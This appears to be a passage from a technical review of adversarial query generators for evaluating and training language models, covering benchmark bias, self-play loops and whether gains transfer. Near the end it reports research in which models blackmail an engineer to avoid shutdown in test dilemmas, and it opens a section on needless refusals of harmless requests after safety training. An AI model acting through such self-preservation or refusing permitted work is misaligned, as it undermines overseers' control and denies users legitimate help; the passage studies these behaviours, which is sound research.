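A generator trained against one model can make that model look worse than an equally good competitor. Suppose models X and Y both have an ordinary error rate of 3.3%. X fails 60% of queries of kind C, which make up 1% of ordinary use. Y fails 2% of those queries but 60% of the queries in some other 1% of ordinary use. If a generator is trained against X and writes only queries of kind C, X will fail 60% of them and Y will fail 2%. A generator trained against Y would reverse the result.

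Testing a model on queries selected because it failed them can even make it appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose developers run 10,000 ordinary queries and keep the 330 that the target gets wrong. If every query of a given kind is equally likely to fail each time, rerunning the same target on those 330 gives a failure rate of about 15%, down from 100%. A new version might show the same drop without being any better. This may help explain why, in OpenAI's tests, prompts that had made earlier models misbehave were such poor predictors of whether a new model would misbehave more or less often.

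Phang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how selecting test items affects model comparisons. They used AFLite, which removes predictable items, to filter the test sets of four datasets: MNLI and SNLI for natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA for common-sense reasoning. They filtered with 18 models of 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested all 18 on every filtered set, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

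Stronger filters generally made the questions harder for every model. On the full MNLI test set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the common-sense datasets fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

The rankings depended on which model did the filtering. On both inference datasets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% after the strongest filters were applied. Eighteen models spread over ten points are only about 0.6 points apart on average, while a score on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points. Small differences in the remaining questions could therefore reorder the models. On the common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed with the filter.

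Filtering lowered the rank of the model that did it the most. Almost every model fell several places when tested on questions it had filtered itself, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom. The questions removed in the first round had high human agreement whichever model did the filtering. Stronger filters left more of the questions that people disagreed on, so comparisons on the filtered sets depended heavily on the questions with the least certain answers.

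Questions written by people showed some of the same bias. People wrote the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI to fool a large version of RoBERTa. That model scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. But Phang and colleagues had too few datasets of this type to draw firm conclusions.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies show related problems, though most don't repeat Phang and colleagues' full comparison. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) notes that GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8% when the exam came out. Because of how the exam's makers had filtered the questions, these low scores were weak evidence of how well the models would do on expert questions in general, or of which model was best.

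*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made existing reasoning tasks harder until they challenged particular reference models, and it acknowledges that fair comparisons between those models and others may be impossible. The choice of reference model also affects how hard the test is. On one logic task, adding more clauses barely increased the difficulty because the reference model solved the problem by writing Python code. If it hadn't used code, the benchmark's makers might have stopped after adding clauses, leaving the task too easy for models that do.

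*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked whether its filtering inflated the scores of models from the five families used to do the filtering. It compared 15 models from those families with three from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, on 2,345 questions. The difference in scores was large, but the paper attributes it to the strength of the Claude and GPT models in the first group. With only three models in the second group, it is hard to tell whether the first group is better or the test is biased.

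A test can be biased towards the model that wrote it if that model wasn't trained against a target. *Silencer* (2025) found this bias in mathematics and language-understanding tests written by seven models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), each model wrote a translation test and judged the answers, and every model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller when the model wrote the test but didn't judge the answers, so using a different judge reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

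Someone could also bias a test deliberately. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) look for ways to reword questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, so that one model's score drops while the others' scores barely change. A reader checking the reworded questions one at a time might find nothing wrong with them.

### Making comparisons fairer

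To find out which model makes fewer mistakes in ordinary use, developers should give both models the same ordinary queries. The usual statistical test needs about 7,000 queries per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3.3% and 2.5%. Fewer may be enough if the models tend to fail on the same queries.

The half-and-half mixture also gives a fair estimate for each model if developers apply the weights, even when the generator trained against only one of the models. The estimate's precision differs between models because the mixture includes more of the failures that the generator has learned to trigger. But since no weight is above 2, the variance for any model is at most about twice what ordinary queries would give.

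Phang and colleagues suggest combining filters from several models to compare models on hard queries. Generators can be combined in the same way, but the pooled queries can still give a misleading comparison. The figures below are invented.

| Source of queries | X's failure rate | Y's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained against X | 60% | 14% |
| Generator trained against Y | 12% | 45% |
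| Generator trained against Z | 20% | 26% |

X fails less often than Y on queries from a generator trained against Z, a model outside the comparison. If developers instead pool equal numbers of queries from the generators trained against X and Y, X fails 36% and Y fails 29.5%. Y looks better on this pool only because the generator trained against X was more successful.

Even this result could be biased if Z shares more weaknesses with Y than with X, for example because the same company built Y and Z. It is safer to train generators against several outside models from different developers and see whether the ranking stays the same. Developers should also check the ranking without the questions on which people disagree, because combining filters seemed unlikely to fix that problem. If the ranking changes with the generator, they should report a separate score for each set of queries and not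 name an overall winner.

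## Retraining the generator and the target in rounds

Developers can also train the target on the hard queries. Once the target has learned from them, the generator is out of date, because it still writes queries that the target can now answer. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, adds that a model needs different training questions at different stages, so the generator has to keep changing. Developers usually handle this by retraining the two models in turn, over repeated rounds.

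### The loop and its settings

1. Hold the target fixed and train the generator against it.
2. Hold the generator fixed and sample a large pool of queries from it.
3. Attach an answer to each query, and discard queries that are invalid, repetitive, too easy or too hard.
4. Train the target on the rest, mixed with ordinary data and queries from earlier rounds.
5. Test the new target on ordinary queries and on saved queries from every earlier round. If it has got worse, go back to the previous version.
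6. Return to step 1.

Papers differ in how much they train each model per round. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give the generator five training steps per round and the target 15. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* updates the generator twice for each update of the target, and updates the target only if there are at least four successful attacks to learn from. If the generator is retrained too little, it falls behind the target. When Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) froze the generator in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the target quickly exhausted what it could learn from the generator's problems. If the generator is retrained too much, it can collapse onto one of the target's weaknesses, and the target then trains on little else.

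Ordinary data matters most in safety training, because a target can resist every attack by refusing every request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore mixes harmless requests into each batch and rewards helpful answers to them. If half the batch is harmless, a target that refuses everything earns only about half the available reward. Ordinary data can also help with reasoning. In the *R-Zero* experiments, training on a mixture of self-made and human-written mathematics problems gave an average score of 45.7% on ten tests, compared with 45.0% for human-written problems alone and 44.3% for self-made problems alone. Training on the self-made problems first and then the human-written ones worked better than mixing them.

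Old queries help the target keep what it has learned. In *R-Diverse*, they make up 30% of the target's training data, and leaving them out lowered its average mathematics score by 1.4 points. *DACE* (2026), a method for safety training, favours old queries that probably still work. If a stored query has made the target fail s times and not fail f times, its estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

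A query that has failed to fool the target eight times in a row has an estimated 10% chance of fooling it on the next try. Because the target keeps changing, the method shrinks its counts of successes and failures every round. If each round halved them, the estimate would rise back to 33% after three rounds without a test. The method also picks queries partly at random, with more randomness where the estimate is less certain, so queries with few tests get another chance.

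### Choosing a reward for the generator

Maximum error is an especially poor reward when the generator and target are retrained in rounds. Impossible queries earn the full reward, but training on them doesn't improve the target. They also take up more of the generator's output as the target improves, as the flawed queries of kind D did in the earlier example.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem in simulated mazes. A generator placed the obstacles and a learner tried to reach a goal. When the generator was rewarded for the learner's failures, it walled off the goal. Placing obstacles at random didn't work well either, because random blocks rarely form a maze.

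Their method, PAIRED, adds a rival that attempts the same mazes as the learner. The generator's reward is regret, the gap between the two. For a query x, with s(x) as a success rate, this is

$$\text{regret}(x) = s_{\text{rival}}(x) - s_{\text{target}}(x).$$

Training pushes the generator and the rival to raise regret and the learner to lower it. An impossible maze produces no regret because the rival and the learner both fail. As the learner masters simple mazes, the generator has to build harder ones that the rival can still solve. Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising the worst-case regret gives a strategy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a strategy exists and that success and failure are clearly separated. Actual training may not reach that minimum.

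With language models, the rival can be a stronger model. A cheaper option is to reward queries that the target gets right about half the time. R-Zero's version is

$$r(x) = 1 - 2\left|s(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler rule that gives 1 if some but not all attempts succeed and 0 otherwise. The table compares the three main choices on invented queries.

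| Query | Target's success rate | Stronger model's success rate | Maximum error | Regret | Half-right reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Learnable | 40% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Maximum error favours the impossible query, while regret and the half-right reward both favour the learnable one. The latter two differ sharply on a query that the target gets right 2% of the time and the stronger model 90%, which scores 0.88 under regret and 0.04 under the half-right reward. The target would gain little from reinforcement learning on such a query, since nearly every attempt fails, but it could still learn by imitating the stronger model's solutions.

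*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the generator with 1 − s(x) when the target's success rate s(x) is between 0 and 1, and with zero at either extreme. This reward is closely related to regret. To reduce noise, PAIRED estimates regret as the rival's best score minus the learner's average score. If the target acts as its own rival, its best score is 1 whenever any attempt succeeds, so the difference is 1 − s(x). The difference is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed.

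Some methods still reward the generator for maximizing the target's error but add a separate check. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, requires the target to answer each question correctly when given retrieved documents. The target with documents in effect serves as a stronger model to compare with the target without them. *J-Zero* (2026) instead rewards low scores from a judge and adds reward terms for validity and diversity.

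### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, one model acts as both generator and target. It writes short Python programs with inputs, and the method runs them to get the outputs. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from examples, and the method checks its answers by running code. The method discards programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice. It also shows the generator some old tasks and tells it to write something different.

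Training used no human-written problems and began with one program, which returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, though it had not practised mathematics. Larger models gained more.

Much of this improvement may have come from practising on checked tasks rather than from learning to write better ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the training with and without the generator's reward, using a slightly different set of tests. The reward raised the coding score from 55.0% to 56.9% but left the mathematics score about the same (47.7% with the reward, 48.0% without). The version without the reward had only one run.

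*CompassPlay* suggests that equally difficult tasks can teach different skills. Its alternative reward is

$$r(x) = \cos\big(\nabla L(x),\, \nabla L_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the two gradients show how changing the model's parameters would affect its loss on the new task and on a set of reference problems. If they point the same way, learning the new task should also help with the reference problems. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, the average scores were 58.4% for coding and 50.4% for mathematics. The mathematics scores varied enough between the three runs that the gain there is uncertain.

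R-Zero uses two copies of a model and doesn't need code. In each round, the generator writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the target answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, and the question goes into training if three to seven of the ten answers match it. The generator loses reward for repeating similar wording within a batch. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven mathematics tests. Training the generator accounted for about two-thirds of this gain, and about a third of the gain with an 8-billion-parameter model. The rest came from using questions written by an untrained generator.

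The improvement did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model fell to 46.5% in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

### ATGen for code tests

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to write software tests, with a faulty program as the target. The generator reads a programming problem and the faulty program, then writes an input and the output a correct program should give. A test succeeds only if the expected output is right and the faulty program gives a different one.

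To make the task harder as the generator improves, another model writes more solutions to the same problem, and the method looks for one that passes the generator's latest test but fails the human-written tests. The method doesn't retrain the model that writes the solutions. Asking that model for deliberately faulty code would take less compute, but the generator might then learn to find artificial bugs instead of natural ones.

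With a 7-billion-parameter generator, 37.0% of the tests were correct and exposed a bug, compared with 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier generator trained on fixed examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the new bugs reached 34.0%, so the loop added only three percentage points.

Raising the limit on the search for hard bugs from 10 attempts to 30 increased the share of inputs that could expose a bug from 48.0% to 49.9%, but lowered the share of expected outputs that were correct from 74.1% to 70.7%. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases, whose correct outputs are also harder for the generator to work out.

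### When both models share a mistake

Majority voting can't keep the answers correct throughout a loop, as running code can. Suppose the target gives a wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. R-Zero's agreement reward gives the question 0.8, and the question passes the filter. Training then rewards the target for the wrong answer. Once all ten answers agree, the filter drops the question as too easy, even though the target still gets it wrong. A generator that started as a copy of the target may well make the same mistake.

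The accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers had fallen to 63% by the third round. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the loop for ten rounds and used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 questions from each. In round ten, 49% of the questions were valid, and the majority answer was right for only 2% of those, or about one in 100 of all the questions checked. The target's average mathematics score rose from 46.2% before any training to a peak of 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

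In round five, R-Zero's filter lowered the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.6%. An ambiguous question can split the answers evenly and so look ideal to the filter, though its designers expected low agreement to reveal flawed questions. To test whether invalid questions did harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the original model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid. It scored 46.5%, hardly better than before training. When they repaired the invalid questions and repeated the training from the original model, it scored 49.9%.

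The paper's own method, R-Quest, starts by teaching the target to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During the loop, the generator loses reward if at least five of nine responses call a question invalid, and some of the labelled questions stay in the target's training data. After ten rounds, the target scored 51.9% and about 95% of the questions were valid.

Even so, only 54.7% of the majority answers to valid questions were right. In a separate test with one response per question, the target rejected 86% of the invalid questions, but its balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

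A shared mistake doesn't show up in the loop's own scores, because the answers may agree more as they become less accurate. Developers can detect it by having people or a stronger model check a sample from every round. In fields where answers can't be checked, developers also have trouble measuring difficulty. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the generator's tasks may then swing between trivial and too hard.

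### Drift towards artificial tasks

A loop can also produce correctly answered questions that aren't worth learning from. Bailey and colleagues trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. For each unsolved theorem, the generator wrote a related one that was meant to be easier. When the generator's reward depended only on the target's success rate, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, over 80% of the statements had conclusions that were alternatives joined by "or". These statements were suitably difficult but did not help the target prove the original theorems. Developers can spot such drift by tracking simple features such as length and structure, and by reading some of the queries.

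Bailey and colleagues multiplied the difficulty reward by a score for relevance and clarity. The score comes from a copy of the starting model that is not retrained on the theorems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter target had solved more of the 3,323 theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison, because the smaller model had far more attempts than the larger one. The new method's eventual solve rate, estimated from a fitted curve, was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

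In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) represent theorems as a network of related statements. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the generator moves through the network at random. To discourage artificially complex theorems, they propose rewarding a measure of diversity based on the network.

A reward for relevance can cause a different kind of drift, toward copying. In *CompassPlay*'s theorem experiments, the generator could see the reference theorem used in its reward. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies of the reference, and many differed only in the names. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score reduced the copying.

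### Repetition, cycling and forgetting

A generator retrained in rounds can also collapse into repeating a few types of question, and a penalty for similar wording may not prevent this. In R-Zero, the five most common types of question grew from 17% of the training questions in round one to 69% in round five. R-Zero's penalty missed much of this repetition because it split the largest type into 22 groups with different wording. *CasePlay* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, where many of the generated questions relied on the same few pieces of knowledge.

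R-Quest compares each question with eight others from the same batch and gives it no difficulty reward if any of them is the same type. If a fraction p of the batch shares a question's type, the question's chance of passing this check is about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. With the check, the five most common types made up only 24% of the training questions in round five. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered the target's scores, possibly because the check rejected harder versions of familiar questions.

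Even when each batch is varied, the loop can keep returning to old weaknesses, which is called cycling. For example, the target might learn to handle queries of kind C, lose that ability while training on kind B, and then face kind C again. Its results on the newest queries would improve each round, but it would make no lasting progress.

*R-Diverse* found signs of this in R-Zero's questions. A judge considered 71% of new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% later. To discourage such repeats, *R-Diverse* compares each new question with a memory M of all the earlier ones:

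$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{e\in M}\cos(\phi(x),e)-\tau_1\Big]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\underset{e\in M}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\phi(x),e)-\tau_2\Big]_+.$$

The brackets mean that only similarity above the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ counts. The first term penalises near copies of any one old question, and the second penalises questions that are close to the old ones in general. Another model turns each question into a Python solution before similarity is measured, so that questions with different stories but the same calculation look alike.

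With *R-Diverse*, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and the target's score rose for five rounds, from 42.6% to 52.6%. R-Zero's score had fallen to 42.9% by the fifth round. But the size of the gain depends on the test setup. When *Questioning the Questions* reran the method, the original model scored 46.2% and *R-Diverse* peaked at 49.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of ten.

Forgetting shows up when a new target does worse on queries from earlier rounds. *R-Diverse* tested the target from every round on 200 questions from each round, to check that its penalties for repetition did not interfere with the difficulty of the questions. The questions still got harder, since the target from the first round answered 55.0% of the first round's questions correctly but only 41.0% of the fifth round's. The results also give no sign of forgetting, because accuracy on the first round's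 questions rose to 60.5% after five rounds. But these tests can't detect the loss of skills that the generator's questions never required, so the loop also needs tests on ordinary queries.

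## Testing whether improvement carries over to ordinary queries

After training on generated failures, a target will usually do better on new queries from the same generator. It may have learned the skill those queries require, or only how to respond to the way the generator writes. In the juggling example, the target might have learned to calculate with 2/7, or only what sort of answer to give when a problem mentions juggling. Either would raise its score on the generator's queries, but only learning the calculation would help people who ask about something else.

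### Four tests and a control

Developers can separate these explanations by testing the target on four sets of queries:

1. **Held-out queries from the same generator.** Developers should set aside whole kinds of query before training, because a random split would put near-copies of the same query in both the training set and the test set.
2. **Queries from a new generator trained against the improved target.** It should start from the same base model as the old generator and make the same number of calls to the target.
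3. **Ordinary queries that no model wrote or selected.** Logged conversations or an independent benchmark can supply them.
4. **Easy queries.** These include questions the target used to answer correctly and harmless requests it used to accept.

The third test may need to be very large. Suppose training cuts the error rate on kind C from 60% to 20% and the improvement carries over fully to real users. The average error rate falls only from 3.3% to 2.9%, and developers would need about 29,000 ordinary queries per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect the improvement on kind C alone, they would need only about 25 ordinary queries of that kind, which they could find by sorting through about 2,500 logged queries. It therefore makes sense to add more ordinary queries of the kinds used in training and report their results separately.

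The fourth test can make an unchanged target seem to get worse, just as retesting a target on its past failures can make it seem to improve. In the running example, an unchanged target would fail about 2.9% of the queries it previously answered correctly on a second try. The improved target has gotten worse on these queries only if it fails more than that.

All four tests need a control, which is a second copy of the original target trained on the same number of ordinary examples with the same settings. Any extra training can help a model, for instance by giving it practice with the answer format, and it can also cause forgetting. Comparing the improved target only with the original would wrongly attribute these effects to the hard queries.

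If the budget allows, developers can train a third copy on a random sample of the generator's queries, including ones the target got right. Comparing this copy with the improved target shows whether selecting the failures was worthwhile. In a similar comparison in the ReverseGen experiments, a generator trained only on examples provided most of the safety benefit.

The table gives the most likely meaning of some common patterns. Each entry compares the improved target with the control.

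| Same generator | New generator | Ordinary queries | Easy queries | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No better | No better | No worse | The target learned the generator's style or fixed one narrow fault |
| Better | Better | No better | No worse | The target resists this type of query, but the skill doesn't carry over or rarely matters in ordinary use |
| Better | Better | Better | No worse | The target learned a skill that carries over |
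| Better | Better | Worse | Worse | The target became too cautious or forgot something |
| No better | No better | Better than the original target, but no better than the control | No worse | Extra training helped, and the hard queries added nothing |

### A randomised trial of adversarial questions

Many early studies lacked a control group. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 741 people that included one. One group wrote questions to fool a model called BERT, another wrote questions to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the control group wrote questions without any model. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and marked the answer to each question in the text. Those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each success. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

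For BERT, the researchers built three training sets of 11,330 questions each, with the same number of questions about each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third, a control, contained ordinary questions. The researchers then trained several models on each set, both on its own and combined with 23,100 existing questions.

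The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference answers, averaged over three older adversarial test sets and over 12 others, which range from news to biology.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Existing, plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Existing, plus a random sample from the same writers | 37.0% | 47.0% |
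| Existing, plus ordinary questions | 28.7% | 47.7% |

The questions that fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's score on adversarial tests by ten points but lowered its score elsewhere by more than four. The random sample produced the same gain with almost no loss elsewhere. Trying to fool a model therefore produced useful questions, but keeping only the successful ones hurt performance on other tests. The drop was larger for BERT itself when it trained on the new questions alone. It averaged 23.4% on the 12 other tests after training on the questions that had fooled it, compared with 33.2% after training on ordinary ones.

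Flawed questions may explain part of the harm, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. BERT answered about 27% of the questions written against it incorrectly. If 5% of all the questions written against it were flawed and BERT got every one of those wrong, nearly a fifth of its wrong answers would be to flawed questions.

The questions that fooled BERT were also less representative. In a sample of 1,130 of them, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large sample of ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked for them less often. They seem to have asked more questions that required reasoning about numbers. RoBERTa scored higher on DROP, which tests such reasoning, after training on the adversarial questions alone (34.1%) than after training on the ordinary ones (24.4%). DROP is one of the 12 other tests, but its makers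 also wrote its questions to fool a model.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round, so their writers never faced an improved model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether more rounds would help. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages from old books and asked people to write statements that either followed from a passage or did not. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third tried to fool a model the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the researchers discarded statements if too many labellers disagreed.

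Three of the researchers and five outside specialists then wrote about 1,000 test statements without using a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results on this test. By round 20, training on statements written against the changing model gave the best results, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Training on statements written against the fixed model gave results in between. Human accuracy was 93.2%, so even with about 700 training statements per passage, the best result was 8.8 percentage points below human accuracy.

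The statements written against the changing model also helped ALBERT, a different model that the writers had not tried to fool. ALBERT reached 85.8% after training on them and 83.1% after training on ordinary statements. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run.

These results show transfer to new statements about the same ten passages. On two inference tests that used other texts, all three training sets left the model about as accurate as before the 20 rounds. Kaushik and colleagues' ordinary tests also used unfamiliar material, so their findings differ less from these than they first appear to.

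### Synthetic adversarial questions

Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used a generator to produce far more questions than people could write. They trained it to imitate a mix of ordinary questions and questions that people had written to fool earlier models. Unlike most of the generators described so far, it never received a reward for making the target fail.

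Six answering models then checked each generated question. If at least five gave the expected answer, the researchers kept the question. Otherwise, they replaced the expected answer with one that at least two models agreed on, or dropped the question if no two models agreed. These checks raised the score of a model trained only on generated questions from 82.6 to 87.0 on ordinary questions and from 45.4 to 57.6 on questions written to fool BERT. The scoring gives partial credit for overlapping words.

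The researchers trained the final target on 314,811 generated questions, then on about 117,600 human-written ones. To test it, they randomly assigned people to try to fool one of several models and paid them a bonus for each success. People fooled this target 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained only on the human-written questions. Because these people adapted to the improved target, the experiment serves the same purpose as training a new generator against it. Scores also rose on nine of the 12 tests that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

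Adding more generated questions did not always help. Another 1.5 million, based on other Wikipedia passages, raised some test scores further, but people could fool the resulting model 12.3% of the time.

The main comparison had no control trained on 314,811 generated ordinary questions, so some of the gain may have come simply from the extra training data. A smaller, fairer experiment compared equal numbers of questions from a generator trained only on ordinary questions and from one trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions. Training on the mixed generator's questions led to better scores on ordinary questions (84.7 against 82.6) and on questions written to fool BERT (44.1 against 32.3). However, the mixed generator was itself trained on more examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

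### What could reconcile the three studies

The three studies differ in several ways at once, and none of them tested each difference separately. The most likely explanations are:

- **Rounds.** Writers facing a fixed model can keep using the same trick, while a changing model forces them to look for new ones. In Wallace and colleagues' study, statements written against the changing model were more varied in wording and led to better results than those written against the fixed model.
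- **Amount of data for each subject.** Kaushik and colleagues used more training examples in total (11,330 against 6,911), but only about three per passage. A few unusual questions about each of thousands of passages may not teach a model much about any of them.
- **Starting point.** Wallace and colleagues began with a model that had already trained on three large inference datasets, and Bartolo and colleagues finished by training on a large human-written set. Hard examples can correct a model that already has the basic skill, but they are a poor substitute for learning it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the questions that fooled BERT still did harm when Kaushik and colleagues added them to existing data.
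- **Checking.** Wallace and colleagues had people check every label, and Bartolo and colleagues filtered and corrected the generated answers. Kaushik and colleagues checked only a sample.

The strongest direct evidence is for checking, because the filtering experiment changed little else and produced large gains. The evidence also favours keeping some of the generator's unsuccessful queries in the training data, which removed nearly all the harm in the randomised trial.

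### Results with newer models

All the models in those studies date from 2020 or earlier. Newer studies use stronger models but rarely run all four tests.

The gain can be smaller on new queries, even when they closely resemble the original ones. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to make small edits that change the correct label of inference examples. After adversarial training, the average error rate for four types of edit fell from 17.7% to 9.2% on the original set, but only from 15.8% to 11.9% on a new one. The drop was about twice as large on the original set, so testing only on that set would have overstated the benefit.

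*AutoRed* (2025) reports a similar pattern in safety training. Llama 3 became much more resistant to held-out attacks from the method's own generator, which the paper attributes to their similar style. Attack success also fell by 25.2% on one outside dataset but hardly changed on another.

Small tests can make transfer look more certain than it is. Pikus and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest, medium, easiest or randomly chosen school mathematics problems, then tested them on 15 much harder competition problems. Only the copy trained on the hardest problems beat the original model, scoring 40%. They report this as a 20% relative improvement, which is one more correct answer out of 15.

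### Hard questions about legal contracts

Grari and colleagues' legal experiment has a larger test and a useful control. They used their expert-comparison score to refine questions about three commercial contracts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and GPT-4o mini as the expert. They then trained the target on those questions and the expert's answers. The test used 491 questions from LegalBench, an existing benchmark of legal reasoning, all about the same contracts.

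| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.5% |
| Paraphrases of the contracts | 149,000 | 71.9% |
| Difficult questions written without testing the target | 147,000 | 75.8% |
| Text about the contracts' main entities and how they relate | 6.7 million | 79.6% |
| Questions refined against the target | 96,000 | 82.7% |

The questions written without testing the target are the control. They account for 6.3 of the 13.2 points gained, so nearly half the improvement came from practice alone on questions about the contracts. The other 6.9 points are probably a real benefit of targeting, since the margin of error for that difference is about five points. The three-point lead over the much larger dataset could be due to chance.

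Other people had already written the benchmark, so the target didn't need to recognise the generator's style to do well on it. Its improvement there is good evidence that it learned something about the contracts. It doesn't show that the target got better at reading contracts in general, because the same three contracts appeared in training and testing. A test on a fourth contract would help to settle that, and ordinary questions on other subjects would show whether the training made the target worse at answering them.

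### Teaching reasons instead of test answers

Anthropic met the same problem when it tried to stop its models from behaving badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. In these tests, a model can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated dilemmas much like those in the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour fell from 22% to 15%.

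They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The model still behaved well in every example, but more often explained why. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations. Anthropic used such data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training data.

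Training on a very different dataset produced improvement that carried over better. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice, so the model itself never has to choose whether to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best results from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on the separate audit.

This success also depended on the quality of the responses. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to follow the constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so advice about other people's dilemmas did little good without carefully reasoned responses. The responses to the test-like dilemmas were not rewritten this way, so the experiment can't separate the new situations'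 contribution to the better transfer from that of the better responses.

In one experiment, training on general documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and that they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

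Developers using a query generator should train on responses that explain the right answer, and should vary the situation as well as the wording. They should also keep at least one audit that the generator has no access to.

### Needless refusals after safety training

A particularly common side effect of safety training is that the target starts refusing harmless requests. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this effect with unusually good controls in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They selected hard queries from an existing pool instead of training a generator. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered each of 5,000 adversarial prompts 64 times, and three judges voted on whether each response was harmful. The researchers then trained copies of the model on about 1,200 prompts that sometimes drew harmful responses, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe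 responses.

In the table, "disguised" requests are harmless but look like attacks, for example because they use elaborate role-play. The mixed versions were also trained on an equal number of disguised requests paired with helpful responses.

| Training data | Successful attacks | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
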